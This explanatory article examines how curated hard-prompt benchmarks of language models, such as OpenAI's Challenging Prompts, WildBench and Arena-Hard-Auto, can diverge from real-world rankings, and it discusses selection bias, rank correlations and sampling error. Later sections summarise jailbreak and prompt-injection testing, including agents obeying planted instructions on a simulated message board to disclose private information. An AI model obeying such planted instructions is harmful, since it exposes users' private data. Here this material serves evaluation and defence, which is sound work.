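# How far benchmarks of curated hard prompts reflect real-world rankings of AI models

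## What does a hard-prompt benchmark measure, and what would make its ranking right?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside evaluators run several models on the same prompts and rank them by score. A hard-prompt benchmark includes prompts because they are difficult, were written to provoke a failure, or were answered wrongly by an earlier model. Such a set is small, often a few hundred prompts, and is not a random sample of what people ask. Its ranking may not match the order of the models in ordinary use, either for capability (how good the answers are) or for safety (how often an answer breaks a rule).

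A model's error rate on hard prompts can be far higher than its error rate in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports results on a set of conversations that earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI calls this set Challenging Prompts, or Production Benchmarks, because the conversations come from production traffic, meaning what users type to a released model. GPT-5.4 Thinking gave an unsafe answer to the harassment prompts 21.0% of the time. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check for rule-breaking responses in a large sample of GPT-5.4 Thinking's real conversations after release. The checker flagged harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 responses, or 0.06%, so the benchmark rate is about 330 times as high. OpenAI warns alongside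 the test results that error rates are "not representative of average production traffic."

The same sentence appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with similar cautions about tests for users under 18 and about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that October for GPT-6.1 Terra, still has a section on Challenging Prompts. For one test of gender bias, OpenAI also uses the score to estimate the bias it expects in use. It chose the test's 600-plus prompts to be about ten times as hard as normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten. This conversion is reliable only if the prompts are harder by the same factor for every model.

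### Why evaluators use hard prompts

Easy prompts stop distinguishing between models once every model answers nearly all of them well. Evaluators call a set of such prompts saturated, and OpenAI says it introduced the Challenging Prompts because its older safety sets had become saturated.

Random samples of real conversations have much the same problem. At 63.4 harassment cases per 100,000 responses, a random sample of 500 would contain 0.3 cases on average, and nearly three in four such samples would contain none. Five hundred prompts as hard as the Challenging Prompts would yield about 105 cases.

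Capability tests have this problem too. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 30 user prompts from each of several topics, using a language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations. With 30 prompts, 53.3% is indistinguishable from chance. A benchmark builder who wants a clear ranking will keep the game-programming prompts and drop the film prompts. But a user who mostly wants film recommendations would lose little by choosing the lower-ranked model.

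An evaluator who uses a set of past failures loses track of how common each kind of conversation is, and so can't calculate a failure rate from the score. Statisticians can correct a deliberately skewed sample if they know how much they skewed it, and Williams and colleagues propose doing this for rare failures. But a set of hand-picked bad cases usually lacks that information.

Williams and colleagues describe pre-release tests as serving two intertwined goals. One is stress-testing, which puts a model into situations that almost never occur in production, and so needs a much higher share of rare and dangerous cases than production traffic contains. The other is estimating which failures will occur after release, and how often. This needs a representative sample, with prompts drawn at random from production traffic so that common and rare uses appear in their true proportions.

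OpenAI still uses adversarial tests for the first job, but has begun to use deployment simulation for the second. This method replays past conversations, replacing the old model's reply with the new model's. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), it cannot be expected to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### Four claims that a score might support

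The most literal reading of a benchmark score is that it predicts how often a model will fail in use. For safety, this is the misbehaviour rate, the share of a model's responses in production traffic that break a given rule, usually stated per 100,000 responses. The prediction is right if it is close to the rate measured after release. The 21.0% for harassment is clearly wrong as a prediction of this kind, and OpenAI does not present it as one.

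A weaker claim is that a benchmark can predict whether a new version will fail more or less often than the last. The same test predicted this correctly for harassment, even though its failure rates were hundreds of times higher than those in production. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the unsafe share on Challenging Prompts rose from 19.0% to 21.0%, and the production rate rose from 56.0 to 63.4 per 100,000.

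A benchmark can also be used to rank several models, as a leaderboard does. Checking that ranking requires a reference ranking, such as one based on user votes or production misbehaviour rates. Getting the full order right is harder than getting the direction right, because ten models make 45 pairs, including pairs of models from different developers, which may fail on quite different prompts.

The last claim is about tail risk, meaning failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample but serious enough to matter. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of one million conversations would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of containing even one case. It is therefore hard to confirm or refute such a claim from ordinary traffic before the harm occurs.

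These claims can come apart. Take three invented models, where B is the successor to A and C the successor to B:

| Model | Unsafe answers on the hard-prompt benchmark | Rule-breaking responses per 100,000 in production | Severe failures per 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 60 | 1 |
| B | 20% | 40 | 8 |
| C | 10% | 50 | 2 |

The benchmark score is far higher than the production failure rate for all three models (500 times the rate for A). It gets the direction of change right from A to B, where both fall, but wrong from B to C, where the score halves and the production failure rate rises by a quarter. From best to worst, the order is C, B, A on the benchmark, B, C, A in production, and A, C, B on severe failures. B therefore fails least often in production but is the most likely to fail severely.

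Accurate estimates of the rates do not guarantee the right order either. Suppose a representative sample gave estimates of 48 per 100,000 for B and 45 for C. Both are within 20% of the true rates, which is good forecasting for rare events, but they rank the two models in the wrong order.

### How to compare two rankings

A model's rank is one plus the number of models with a better score, so tied models share a rank. In the table above, the models rank C, B, A on the benchmark and B, C, A in production.

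The simplest comparison is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. Here the rankings agree on A against B and A against C but not on B against C, so pairwise agreement is two out of three, or 67%. Guessing would give 50% on average. Kendall's tau uses the same counts, subtracting the disagreeing pairs from the agreeing pairs and dividing by the total number of pairs. It ranges from -1 (exact reversal) to 1 (identical order), and here it is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

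Spearman's rho, the most common rank correlation in this literature, uses the same scale but looks at how many places each model moves. With d for the difference between a model's two ranks and n for the number of models, and no ties, the formula is

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Model A does not move, and B and C move one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2. Rho is then 1 − 12/24, or 0.5.

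*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compared two safety tests on 11 models. The tests ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, which is 96% pairwise agreement and a Kendall's tau of 0.93. Spearman's rho was 0.973. If there were no ties, these figures mean that one model sits two places higher or lower on one list than on the other, and the two models it passed each shift by one.

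A high correlation can arise by chance when few models are compared. Three models have only six possible orders, so a benchmark of pure noise would match the reference perfectly one time in six. The correlation also depends on which models are included. Adding two obsolete models to the invented table, fourth and fifth on both lists, raises rho from 0.5 to 0.9, but B and C are still reversed, so the higher correlation doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

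Sampling noise is the other problem. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the test were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. For a share p on n prompts, the interval runs roughly from p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to p + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If the harassment set held 500 prompts, GPT-5.4's 21.0% would have an interval from 17.4% to 24.6%, and GPT-5.2's 19.0% one from 15.6% to 22.4%. The intervals overlap widely, so the rise could be due to chance. Overlap does not prove that two models are equal, because both answer the same prompts and a prompt-by-prompt comparison can detect smaller differences. Separability is benchmark builders' term for the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap. A test can have high separability and still rank models in the wrong order, because confidence intervals account for chance in which prompts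 were sampled but not for the choice of what kinds of prompts to sample from.

### WildChat and Chatbot Arena

Companies rarely let outsiders see production traffic, so researchers lean on two public substitutes.

Several benchmarks take their hard prompts from WildChat, a collection of about one million conversations with ChatGPT models. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and demonstrations. Visitors needed no account but had to agree twice that the researchers could publish their chats. The chats came from 204,736 internet addresses, with the United States (22%), Russia (16%) and China (10%) contributing the most. About three quarters of the conversations used the older GPT-3.5.

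Zhao and colleagues suspect that most of their users were connected to IT, and that links posted on Reddit drew in particular communities. They expected many coding questions as a result. But in a sample of 1,000 conversations, an automatic classifier put only 6.7% of the English ones under coding and 62% under assistance or creative writing. Anonymity probably had a stronger effect, since at least one of two toxicity detectors flagged over 10% of user messages.

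Sheahan and Carroll point out that the chats are also two to three years out of date and mostly very brief, with little of the long, tool-using work people now give to models. In their sample of the data, 3% of conversations were just a greeting. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes of apparently non-conversational activity in the later months and uses only data from before September 2024.

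Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in spring 2023, collects both prompts and judgements. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the platform chooses the pair, the visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and the names appear only after the vote. The site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. By the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the total had passed three million votes and the project had its own website under the name LMArena.

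To turn votes into a ranking, Chiang and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. To allow for noise, a model's reported rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. Two models with overlapping intervals can therefore share first place.

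Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models, and warned that prompts from a chat website may not reflect production or specialist use. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns. Voters picked the answer they preferred and did not rate safety separately, so an Arena ranking can serve as a reference for helpfulness but hardly for misbehaviour rates.

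Even the private data covers only part of real-world use. The production rates of Williams and colleagues come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and everything that other companies' software sends directly to the models.

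## How are the hard prompts chosen?

Some hard-prompt benchmarks consist of difficult prompts filtered from logs of real conversations. Others consist of conversations that earlier models handled badly, or of new prompts written to provoke one particular failure. All three methods exclude most ordinary requests, but they exclude different ones, so the method affects which conclusions about ordinary use a score can support.

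### Filtering user logs by difficulty

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) selects 1,024 tasks from the roughly one million conversations in WildChat. The first filters removed requests shorter than 10 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) or longer than 3,000, conversations with more than five turns, and everything not in English. The lower limit removes greetings, but also short factual questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which is about seven tokens long. The upper limit excludes requests with a long document pasted in, and the turn limit excludes long sessions in which a user and a model rework the same text or program.

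The team also removed toxic conversations, because it wanted to test capability rather than content moderation. This excludes a sizeable share of WildChat, where detectors had flagged over a tenth of user messages. For a safety test of its o1 models, OpenAI (2024) instead kept the 200 WildChat conversations that scored highest in each category of a moderation tool. Two test sets from the same log can therefore have almost no conversations in common.

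Two further steps removed information about how common each request is. Lin and colleagues used software to represent each request's meaning as a list of numbers, then discarded near-duplicates, so a request that hundreds of people typed in almost the same words appears only once. They also kept only the last conversation from each device, so someone who used the chatbot every day counts no more than someone who tried it once.

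The team then filtered the remaining tasks by difficulty. Three models (GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus) rated each task on a five-point scale from "very easy" to "very hard", and the team dropped a task if all three rated it easy or very easy. This rule was fairly lenient, because one higher rating was enough to keep a task. The ratings were based on how much knowledge and reasoning a task seemed to need, and the team did not check at this stage whether models actually got it wrong.

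The team then drew 1,500 of the remaining tasks at random, keeping the mix of task types close to WildChat's. Human reviewers, helped by GPT-4-Turbo's summaries of what each user wanted, removed the nonsensical tasks and kept 1,024. The matching preserves the proportions of 12 broad categories but not the difficulty within them. If a tenth of WildChat's tasks are editing, about a tenth of WildBench's are too, but they are the more demanding editing tasks. The average request in WildBench is 979 characters long, compared with 165 in AlpacaEval, an older benchmark with many simple instructions.

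Arena-Hard-Auto is a stricter selection from a different log. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, non-English prompts and all conversations of more than one turn. Clustering software then sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it found:

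- specificity
- domain knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- real-world application

Li and colleagues discarded every prompt with fewer than six points and every topic with an average score below five. A little over 500 topics remained, about one in eight. The team picked 250 of these at random and took two prompts from each, for a total of 500 prompts.

A prompt must have at least six of the seven qualities to be included. A request for a wedding poem may be specific, creative and useful in real life, but it hardly requires technical accuracy, problem-solving or domain knowledge, so it would be excluded. A request to fix an online shop's checkout code could have nearly all of the qualities. Li and colleagues report game development and mathematical proofs among the high-scoring topics and "Flirty Texting Strategies" among the low-scoring ones. They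 describe the selected prompts as mostly well-defined, technical problem-solving.

In a test on 200 prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's labels agreed with the majority view of three other models 85.6% of the time. This is evidence that language models apply the seven criteria in much the same way. The test didn't measure whether users would call the same prompts difficult or care more about them.

Taking two prompts from every chosen topic also gives a topic with thousands of prompts in the log the same weight as one with a few dozen. This is sensible for a builder who wants variety, but the average score gives little guidance to a user who spends most of the day on one topic.

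Lin and colleagues count over 57% of Arena-Hard-Auto as coding and debugging. Their own set is more evenly spread, which they present as its main advantage. They were promoting a rival benchmark, and the two sets draw on different logs, so the filter may not explain the whole gap. Still, a rule that requires six of those seven qualities very probably favours code. Coding makes up only about 7% of English conversations in WildChat.

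Li and colleagues also ran their procedure on 150,000 queries from WildChat, the same log that WildBench comes from. About 4,500 prompts (3%) passed, covering 185 topics. They took two prompts from each of the 125 highest-scoring topics to make Wild-Hard-Auto. The procedure doesn't restore WildChat's original mix of tasks, so a benchmark drawn from real users' conversations can still have a quite different mix.

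The two benchmarks also differ in how they score answers. For WildBench, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote a checklist of five to ten questions for each task, such as whether an essay reaches the length the user asked for. GPT-4-Turbo then uses the checklist to mark each answer from 1 to 10, or to compare it with the answers of three baseline models. If a task has earlier turns, they come from the log, including the original chatbot's replies, and the tested model writes only the next reply. For Arena-Hard-Auto, a judge model such as GPT-4-Turbo compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 twice, reversing their order the second time. GPT-4-Turbo helped choose the prompts and judged the answers, and a version of it was also one of the ranked models.

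Both sets date from 2024, as do the models used to judge which prompts were hard. Li and colleagues spent only about $500 scoring 200,000 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo, so a benchmark builder could cheaply repeat the selection with newer logs and stronger raters.

### Collecting past failures

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts come from conversations in which models had already made mistakes. This avoids selecting prompts that look difficult but that every model answers easily.

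The set first appeared in July 2025 in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, under the name Production Benchmarks. OpenAI's older "standard" test of disallowed content had stopped being useful. ChatGPT agent scored 100% on six of its eight categories and at least 98.8% on the others, which left almost no room for a safer model to score higher. On the new set, the same model's rate of safe answers ranged from 80.3% (threatening harassment) to 98.9% (extremism). The new conversations also had many turns, unlike the old ones.

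OpenAI has changed how it describes the set. In the agent card and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the following month, it called the conversations "representative of production data", though it added that it had designed the set to be more challenging. In the 2026 cards it calls them representative of *challenging examples* from production data. The later wording is much better, because a reader of the first version could easily have concluded that ChatGPT agent gave unsafe answers in a fifth of ordinary conversations that touched on harassment.

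OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) contains the clearest statement of the selection rule. OpenAI was adding two categories, mental health and emotional reliance on the chatbot, and said it had based the tests on cases that its models at the time handled less than ideally. Which prompts count as hard therefore depends on which models were used to choose them, and when. A model whose failures supplied the prompts starts at a disadvantage to its successor that doesn't reflect how the two compare in general.

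The first scores on the new categories fit this account. The August version of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, gave safe answers to 27.3% of the mental health prompts and 50.7% of the emotional reliance prompts. The October version reached 92.6% and 97.6%. On the 11 older categories, the largest gain between the same two versions was 12.5 percentage points. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on these behaviours, so a good part of the jump is surely real. But we can't tell from the scores alone how much of it came from choosing conversations in which the older models had done badly.

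The August model passed some of these prompts, even though the collection is of failures. This is possible because an answer can be less than ideal without breaking a rule, and because a model may fail a prompt on one attempt and pass it on another.

Such a set leaves out almost all ordinary use, because models handle almost all of it acceptably. It also leaves out some failures, because OpenAI can include only those it has noticed in existing models. Williams and colleagues warn that traditional tests may not trigger new kinds of misbehaviour that a new model introduces.

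The categories also seem to be small. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) doesn't give the number of prompts, but the scores can be used to estimate it. The scores of seven models on gore range from 0.585 to 0.877, and all are multiples of 1/65, rounded to three decimal places. The extremism scores are all multiples of 1/53. If each model answered each prompt once, the smallest sets that fit these scores have 65 and 53 conversations. The same calculation gives about 300 for non-violent crime. With 53 prompts, one more failure lowers the score by 1.9 percentage points.

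The set of prompts has also changed between cards. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged its harassment and hate categories, renamed "violence" as "gore", and warned readers not to compare the scores directly with those in earlier cards. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the new table's scores on the merged category are identical to the scores on the old hate category in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI appears to have carried the old figures over. If so, the row compares older and newer models on different prompts.

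GPT-5.5's score in that row rose from 86.8% in April to 100% in July. OpenAI had already traced the low April figure to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow but which had been counted as failures. Such mistakes probably matter more in a hard set than in a random sample, because conversations that earlier models got wrong will often be close to the line between allowed and forbidden. Over the same three months, GPT-5.5's scores fell in other categories, such as self-harm (95.9% to 91.7%). OpenAI generally explains such changes by saying that it tests the latest version of each model and that results vary somewhat between runs.

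By September 2026, OpenAI had broadened the measure. Until then it had reported the share of answers that were "not unsafe", looking only at what the model wrote. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it reports a "safe completion rate", which counts a completion as safe only if both the response and the model's actions comply with its policies. This matters for models that can make purchases or send messages, since a harmless closing message may follow a harmful act. OpenAI runs the test without the additional filters used in its products, so even on a representative sample the results would tend to overstate how much unsafe content reaches users.

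According to the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI built its gender bias test in a similar way, from prompts that often led GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, to give biased answers. A newer model may have different weak points, so prompts that are ten times as hard as normal traffic for GPT-4o-mini may not be that hard for the newer model.

*GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI's release announcement from March, describes a test on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. Users can flag only the errors they notice and bother to report, so an error about a person's home town is more likely to enter the set than one about a medicine they have never heard of, although the error about the medicine may do more harm.

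The result also depends on whether OpenAI counts errors by claim or by response. On this set, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims per response, so each response had more chances to contain an error.

Since the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI has reported two measures: whether a response contains any factual error, and whether it repeats the specific error the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and was significantly less likely to repeat a flagged one. The second measure is easier for a new model to improve on, because a model that made just as many mistakes as the old one, but different ones, would repeat few of the flagged errors. It would appear much better on that measure while showing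 little or no progress on the first.

### Writing prompts to provoke a failure

The remaining approach does not need user logs. A tester decides which behaviour to look for and writes prompts, or has a model generate them, until the set covers it. These prompts can describe situations that no user has yet been in. The tester also judges how many prompts of each kind to include, so their proportions do not show how often those situations occur in real use.

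OpenAI replaced its jailbreak tests after models saturated them, as it did with its tests of disallowed content. In 2025 it used StrongReject, which combines forbidden requests with known jailbreaks. ChatGPT agent answered 98.7% to 99.6% of these prompts safely, depending on the category. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced the test with longer simulated attacks based on the work of its red team, who try to make models misbehave.

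OpenAI also tests GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of attacks written by other language models. It instructed these attacker models to break through the defences of past GPT models, and says it therefore expects lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's lead over its predecessors thus comes from how the prompts were made. Attacker models also produced material for Astra's training, so Astra could have merely learned to resist familiar attacks. OpenAI took half the test prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training, which is a reasonable check for this.

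Other tests have no fixed prompts. The attacker reads the model's answer and adjusts its next message, so two models soon face different conversations. OpenAI scores these tests by the worst case: with a budget of n attempts, a model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If an attack works with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

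1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1% and 15 attempts, this comes to 14%. A report could truthfully give the same model's failure rate as 1% or 14%, but neither number measures how often it fails for ordinary users, most of whom never attack it.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, curated 1,810 hidden-instruction attacks from attack competitions held earlier in 2026. In these attacks, text on a web page or in a tool's output is meant to redirect an AI agent. Across 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

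Testers may also revise a scenario until it produces the behaviour they are looking for. In one test for GPT-6 Astra, an agent with a browsing task can reach a simulated message board that contains improper instructions, such as disclosing private information. OpenAI says it repeatedly revised this test to bring out the unwanted behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. The 52% depends on how long the designers kept revising the test and which models they tried along the way, as well as on GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

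The builders do not make the same claims for all these sets:

| Set | Source of prompts | Selection rule | Size | Grader or measure | Intended claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | WildChat | At least one of three models rates the task above "easy"; task types in WildChat's proportions | 1,024 | GPT-4-Turbo with a checklist for each task | How well models handle real users' harder tasks |
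| Arena-Hard-Auto | Chatbot Arena | At least six of seven qualities; two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics | 500 | A language model compares each answer with an older GPT-4's | Which models Arena voters prefer |
| Challenging Prompts | ChatGPT traffic | Earlier models responded badly | Apparently 53 for extremism, 65 for gore | A language model applies OpenAI's policies | Whether newer models are safer on difficult cases |
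| User-flagged factuality set | ChatGPT traffic | A user reported a factual error | Undisclosed | Any factual error; repetition of the flagged error | Whether newer models make fewer errors where errors are likely |
| Gender bias test | Prompts based on real-world scenarios | GPT-4o-mini often gave biased answers | Over 600 | GPT-4o rates harmful differences between answers | Expected bias in ordinary use, after division by ten |
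| Fixed jailbreak set for GPT-6 Astra | Attacker models | Written to defeat earlier GPT models | Undisclosed | Share of attacks that the model refuses | Resistance to known kinds of attack |

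## How can selecting hard prompts change the order of models?

A model's failure rate in use is an average over the kinds of prompt that users send, in which common kinds count for more than rare ones. If kind 1 makes up a share w₁ of production traffic and the model fails on a fraction f₁ of those prompts, and so on for the other kinds, then

failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Rare and difficult kinds of prompts make up most or all of a hard-prompt benchmark, a larger share than in real-world use. A model still fails on the same fraction of each kind, but these kinds count for more in its overall score. Two models can therefore swap places if each handles some kinds better than the other.

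Suppose that hard prompts make up 0.1% of traffic, and that two models have these failure rates:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on ordinary prompts | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Failure rate on hard prompts | 20% | 10% |
| Failures on ordinary prompts, per 100,000 prompts in use | about 10 | about 50 |
| Failures on hard prompts, per 100,000 prompts in use | 20 | 10 |
| All failures per 100,000 prompts in use | about 30 | about 60 |

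Model B fails half as often as model A on a benchmark of hard prompts, but twice as often in use. B fails on only four more of every 10,000 ordinary prompts than A does, but users send 999 ordinary prompts for every hard one, so these extra failures outnumber the ones B avoids on hard prompts.

If h is the share of hard prompts in traffic, A fails less often than B as long as

0.0001(1 − h) + 0.2h < 0.0005(1 − h) + 0.1h,

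which simplifies to h < 0.0004/0.1004, or about 0.4%. Above that share, B is the safer model. In a counselling app where 1% of messages are hard, A would fail about 210 times per 100,000 and B about 150. The benchmark would then rank the two models correctly for the counselling app and wrongly for the general chatbot. An evaluator who knows the true shares can correct for this by reweighting, but only with results for ordinary prompts too, and a set of hard prompts contains none.

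If one model is better on every kind of prompt, changing the share of each kind in a benchmark can't reverse the order. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a more general guarantee in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They place every prompt on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and look at how the gap between two models changes along it. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty, and let W be the average distance the benchmark's prompts would have to move along the scale to match the mix of difficulties one cares about. The gap on the benchmark then differs from the gap on that mix by at most L × W, so the order can't flip if the gap on that mix is larger than L × W.

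If ordinary prompts in the example are at 0, hard ones are at 1, and the gap changes steadily in between, L is 0.1004. The true gap is 0.0003, so the guarantee holds only if W is below 0.003. This means that up to about 0.4% of the test set can be hard prompts, the same threshold as before. A benchmark of only hard prompts has a W of 0.999. The guarantee is therefore of little help for safety tests, where the true gaps between models are tiny and the test sets are far from normal traffic. It is more useful for capability tests in which models differ by several percentage points.

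Sun and colleagues also measured the difficulty of the questions in 25 popular benchmarks. In ten of them, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty scale to be evenly spread. The team uses an even spread as a neutral default when nobody knows which difficulties matter, not as an estimate of what people ask. If most real requests are easy, an evenly spread benchmark still gives hard questions too much weight.

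Real models have different strengths. *InclusionMed* (2026) compares 22 models on five medical benchmarks. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, came eighth on reasoning about clinical questions and twentieth on tasks that require taking actions, such as working through an electronic health record. Its place in a combined ranking depends on how much weight each kind of task gets.

Prompt length may matter too. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) uses votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how the ranking of five older models changes as prompts get longer. It assumes that each model's Bradley-Terry score changes linearly with prompt length, and finds that some models change places. This matters for benchmarks with long requests, such as WildBench. But the estimates become less certain for longer prompts,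 and beyond a certain length they are too uncertain to rank several of the models. Straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, so a crossing among the longest prompts is weak evidence that the models really change places.

### Prompts chosen because a particular model failed

A different bias arises when evaluators keep prompts because a particular model got them wrong. For example, in a pool of 1,000 prompts, model X might fail 2% of the time on 900 of them and 50% of the time on the other 100. If X answers each prompt once, it will fail on about 18 easier prompts and 50 harder ones. The evaluator keeps these 68 as a hard set.

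X failed all 68 prompts in the hard set during the run used to select them. If X answers the same prompts again, it will fail only about 25 of them, or 37%, because some of the original failures were bad luck. This is called regression to the mean. An evaluator who compared X's original answers with a new model's answers would see a large improvement even if the new model were an exact copy of X.

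Testing X again removes that error, but the hard set is still biased against X. Suppose model Y also fails on 68 of the 1,000 prompts, but its failures are unrelated to X's. On the hard set, Y will fail about 7% of the time and X 37%, although the two do equally well on the full pool. Real models share many weaknesses, especially successive models from one developer, so the bias is usually smaller. It still favours any model whose failures were not used to choose the prompts.

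OpenAI's tables mostly avoid the first problem because they compare new models with fresh results for the latest versions of older models. The second problem remains, for example in the fixed set of jailbreaks on which OpenAI expects earlier models to do worse than GPT-6 Astra. But Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt to each model's answers, so its lead is unlikely to come only from the choice of prompts.

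Phang, Chen and colleagues studied this bias in 2021, before today's chatbots existed, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They made hard versions of four language tests with an algorithm called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on one language model's internal representations of the questions. This model is called the adversary. AFLite discards the questions that most of the classifiers answer correctly and repeats the process on the rest. The team did this with 18 different adversaries and ranked the same 18 models on each resulting set.

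One of the four tests, MNLI, measures how well models can tell whether one sentence follows from another. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version. On the version filtered with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The order of the models changed with the choice of adversary. Nearly every model fell several places on the set filtered with that model as the adversary, and none rose.

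Part of this instability may be noise. As Phang and colleagues point out, when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. On the two tests that were harder for the models before filtering, the stronger models still tended to rank higher afterwards. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the team trained them separately for each task. The study provides good evidence that the bias exists, but little evidence of how large it is for current chatbots.

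Filtering also kept more of the questions where human annotators had disagreed about the right answer. The comparison between models then depends heavily on questions whose official answers may be wrong.

Whether selecting hard prompts changes the order of models depends largely on how many of them take part in the selection. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) studies seven language models used as graders. Its main hard subset contains the 245 items, out of 2,092, that at least one of the seven got wrong, and the researchers call it biased by construction. But this rule cannot change the order of those seven graders on the same answers, because it removes only items that all of them got right. Each grader keeps all its errors, so their error rates all rise by the same factor. A grader with 100 errors, for example, goes from an error rate of 4.8% to one of 41%. An eighth model would gain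 an unfair advantage, because the subset leaves out any errors it makes on the other 1,847 items.

The researchers built a second hard set to avoid the problem. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to add a small flaw to the better answer in each pair and some true statements to the worse one, which produced 139 usable items. Invented facts were the main error in 62% of the first hard set and 28% of the second, so changing the selection method changed the mix of errors that graders had to detect.

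Another solution is to choose whole benchmarks of suitable difficulty instead of individual questions that models failed. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of what changes when a company switches models, first ran a trial of 30 random questions from each of 11 benchmarks, asking three models each question ten times. It looked for benchmarks with many questions that at least one model got right between 10% and 90% of the time, since a question that every model always passes or always fails can't reveal a change. It chose three benchmarks and excluded the trial results from the main analysis, which used a fresh random sample of questions from two of them and every question from the third. A lucky or unlucky answer in the trial therefore could not affect whether a particular question was included.

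Using a model to write a test does not always disadvantage that model or others in its family. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) had GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models each generate a set of puzzles in which the task was to spot the odd passage in a text. On average, models did about as well on puzzles from their own family as other models did, and no family scored highest on its own puzzles. This doesn't contradict Phang and colleagues, who selected questions by how difficult the adversary found them.

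### Sampling error in small sets

Even a fair selection rule can put models in the wrong order by chance if it selects few prompts. For a model that answers 80% of prompts correctly, the margin of error (half the width of the 95% confidence interval) is 10.8 percentage points with 53 prompts, apparently the size of OpenAI's extremism set, 3.5 points with 500 prompts, and 1.1 points with 5,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

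Suppose two models would score 80% and 82% on an endless supply of similar prompts. If their errors are unrelated, a test with 500 prompts will put them in the wrong order about one time in five.

Comparing two models prompt by prompt can give a smaller margin of error than comparing their total scores. Suppose one model gets 80% of 500 prompts right and the other gets 83%. If the scores are treated as unrelated, the margin of error on the three-point gap is 4.8 points, so the gap could easily be chance. But if there are only 35 prompts that just one model gets right, 25 for the higher-scoring model and 10 for the other, the margin shrinks to 2.3 points, and the gap is larger than chance would normally produce. When evaluators publish only total scores, no one else can do this calculation.

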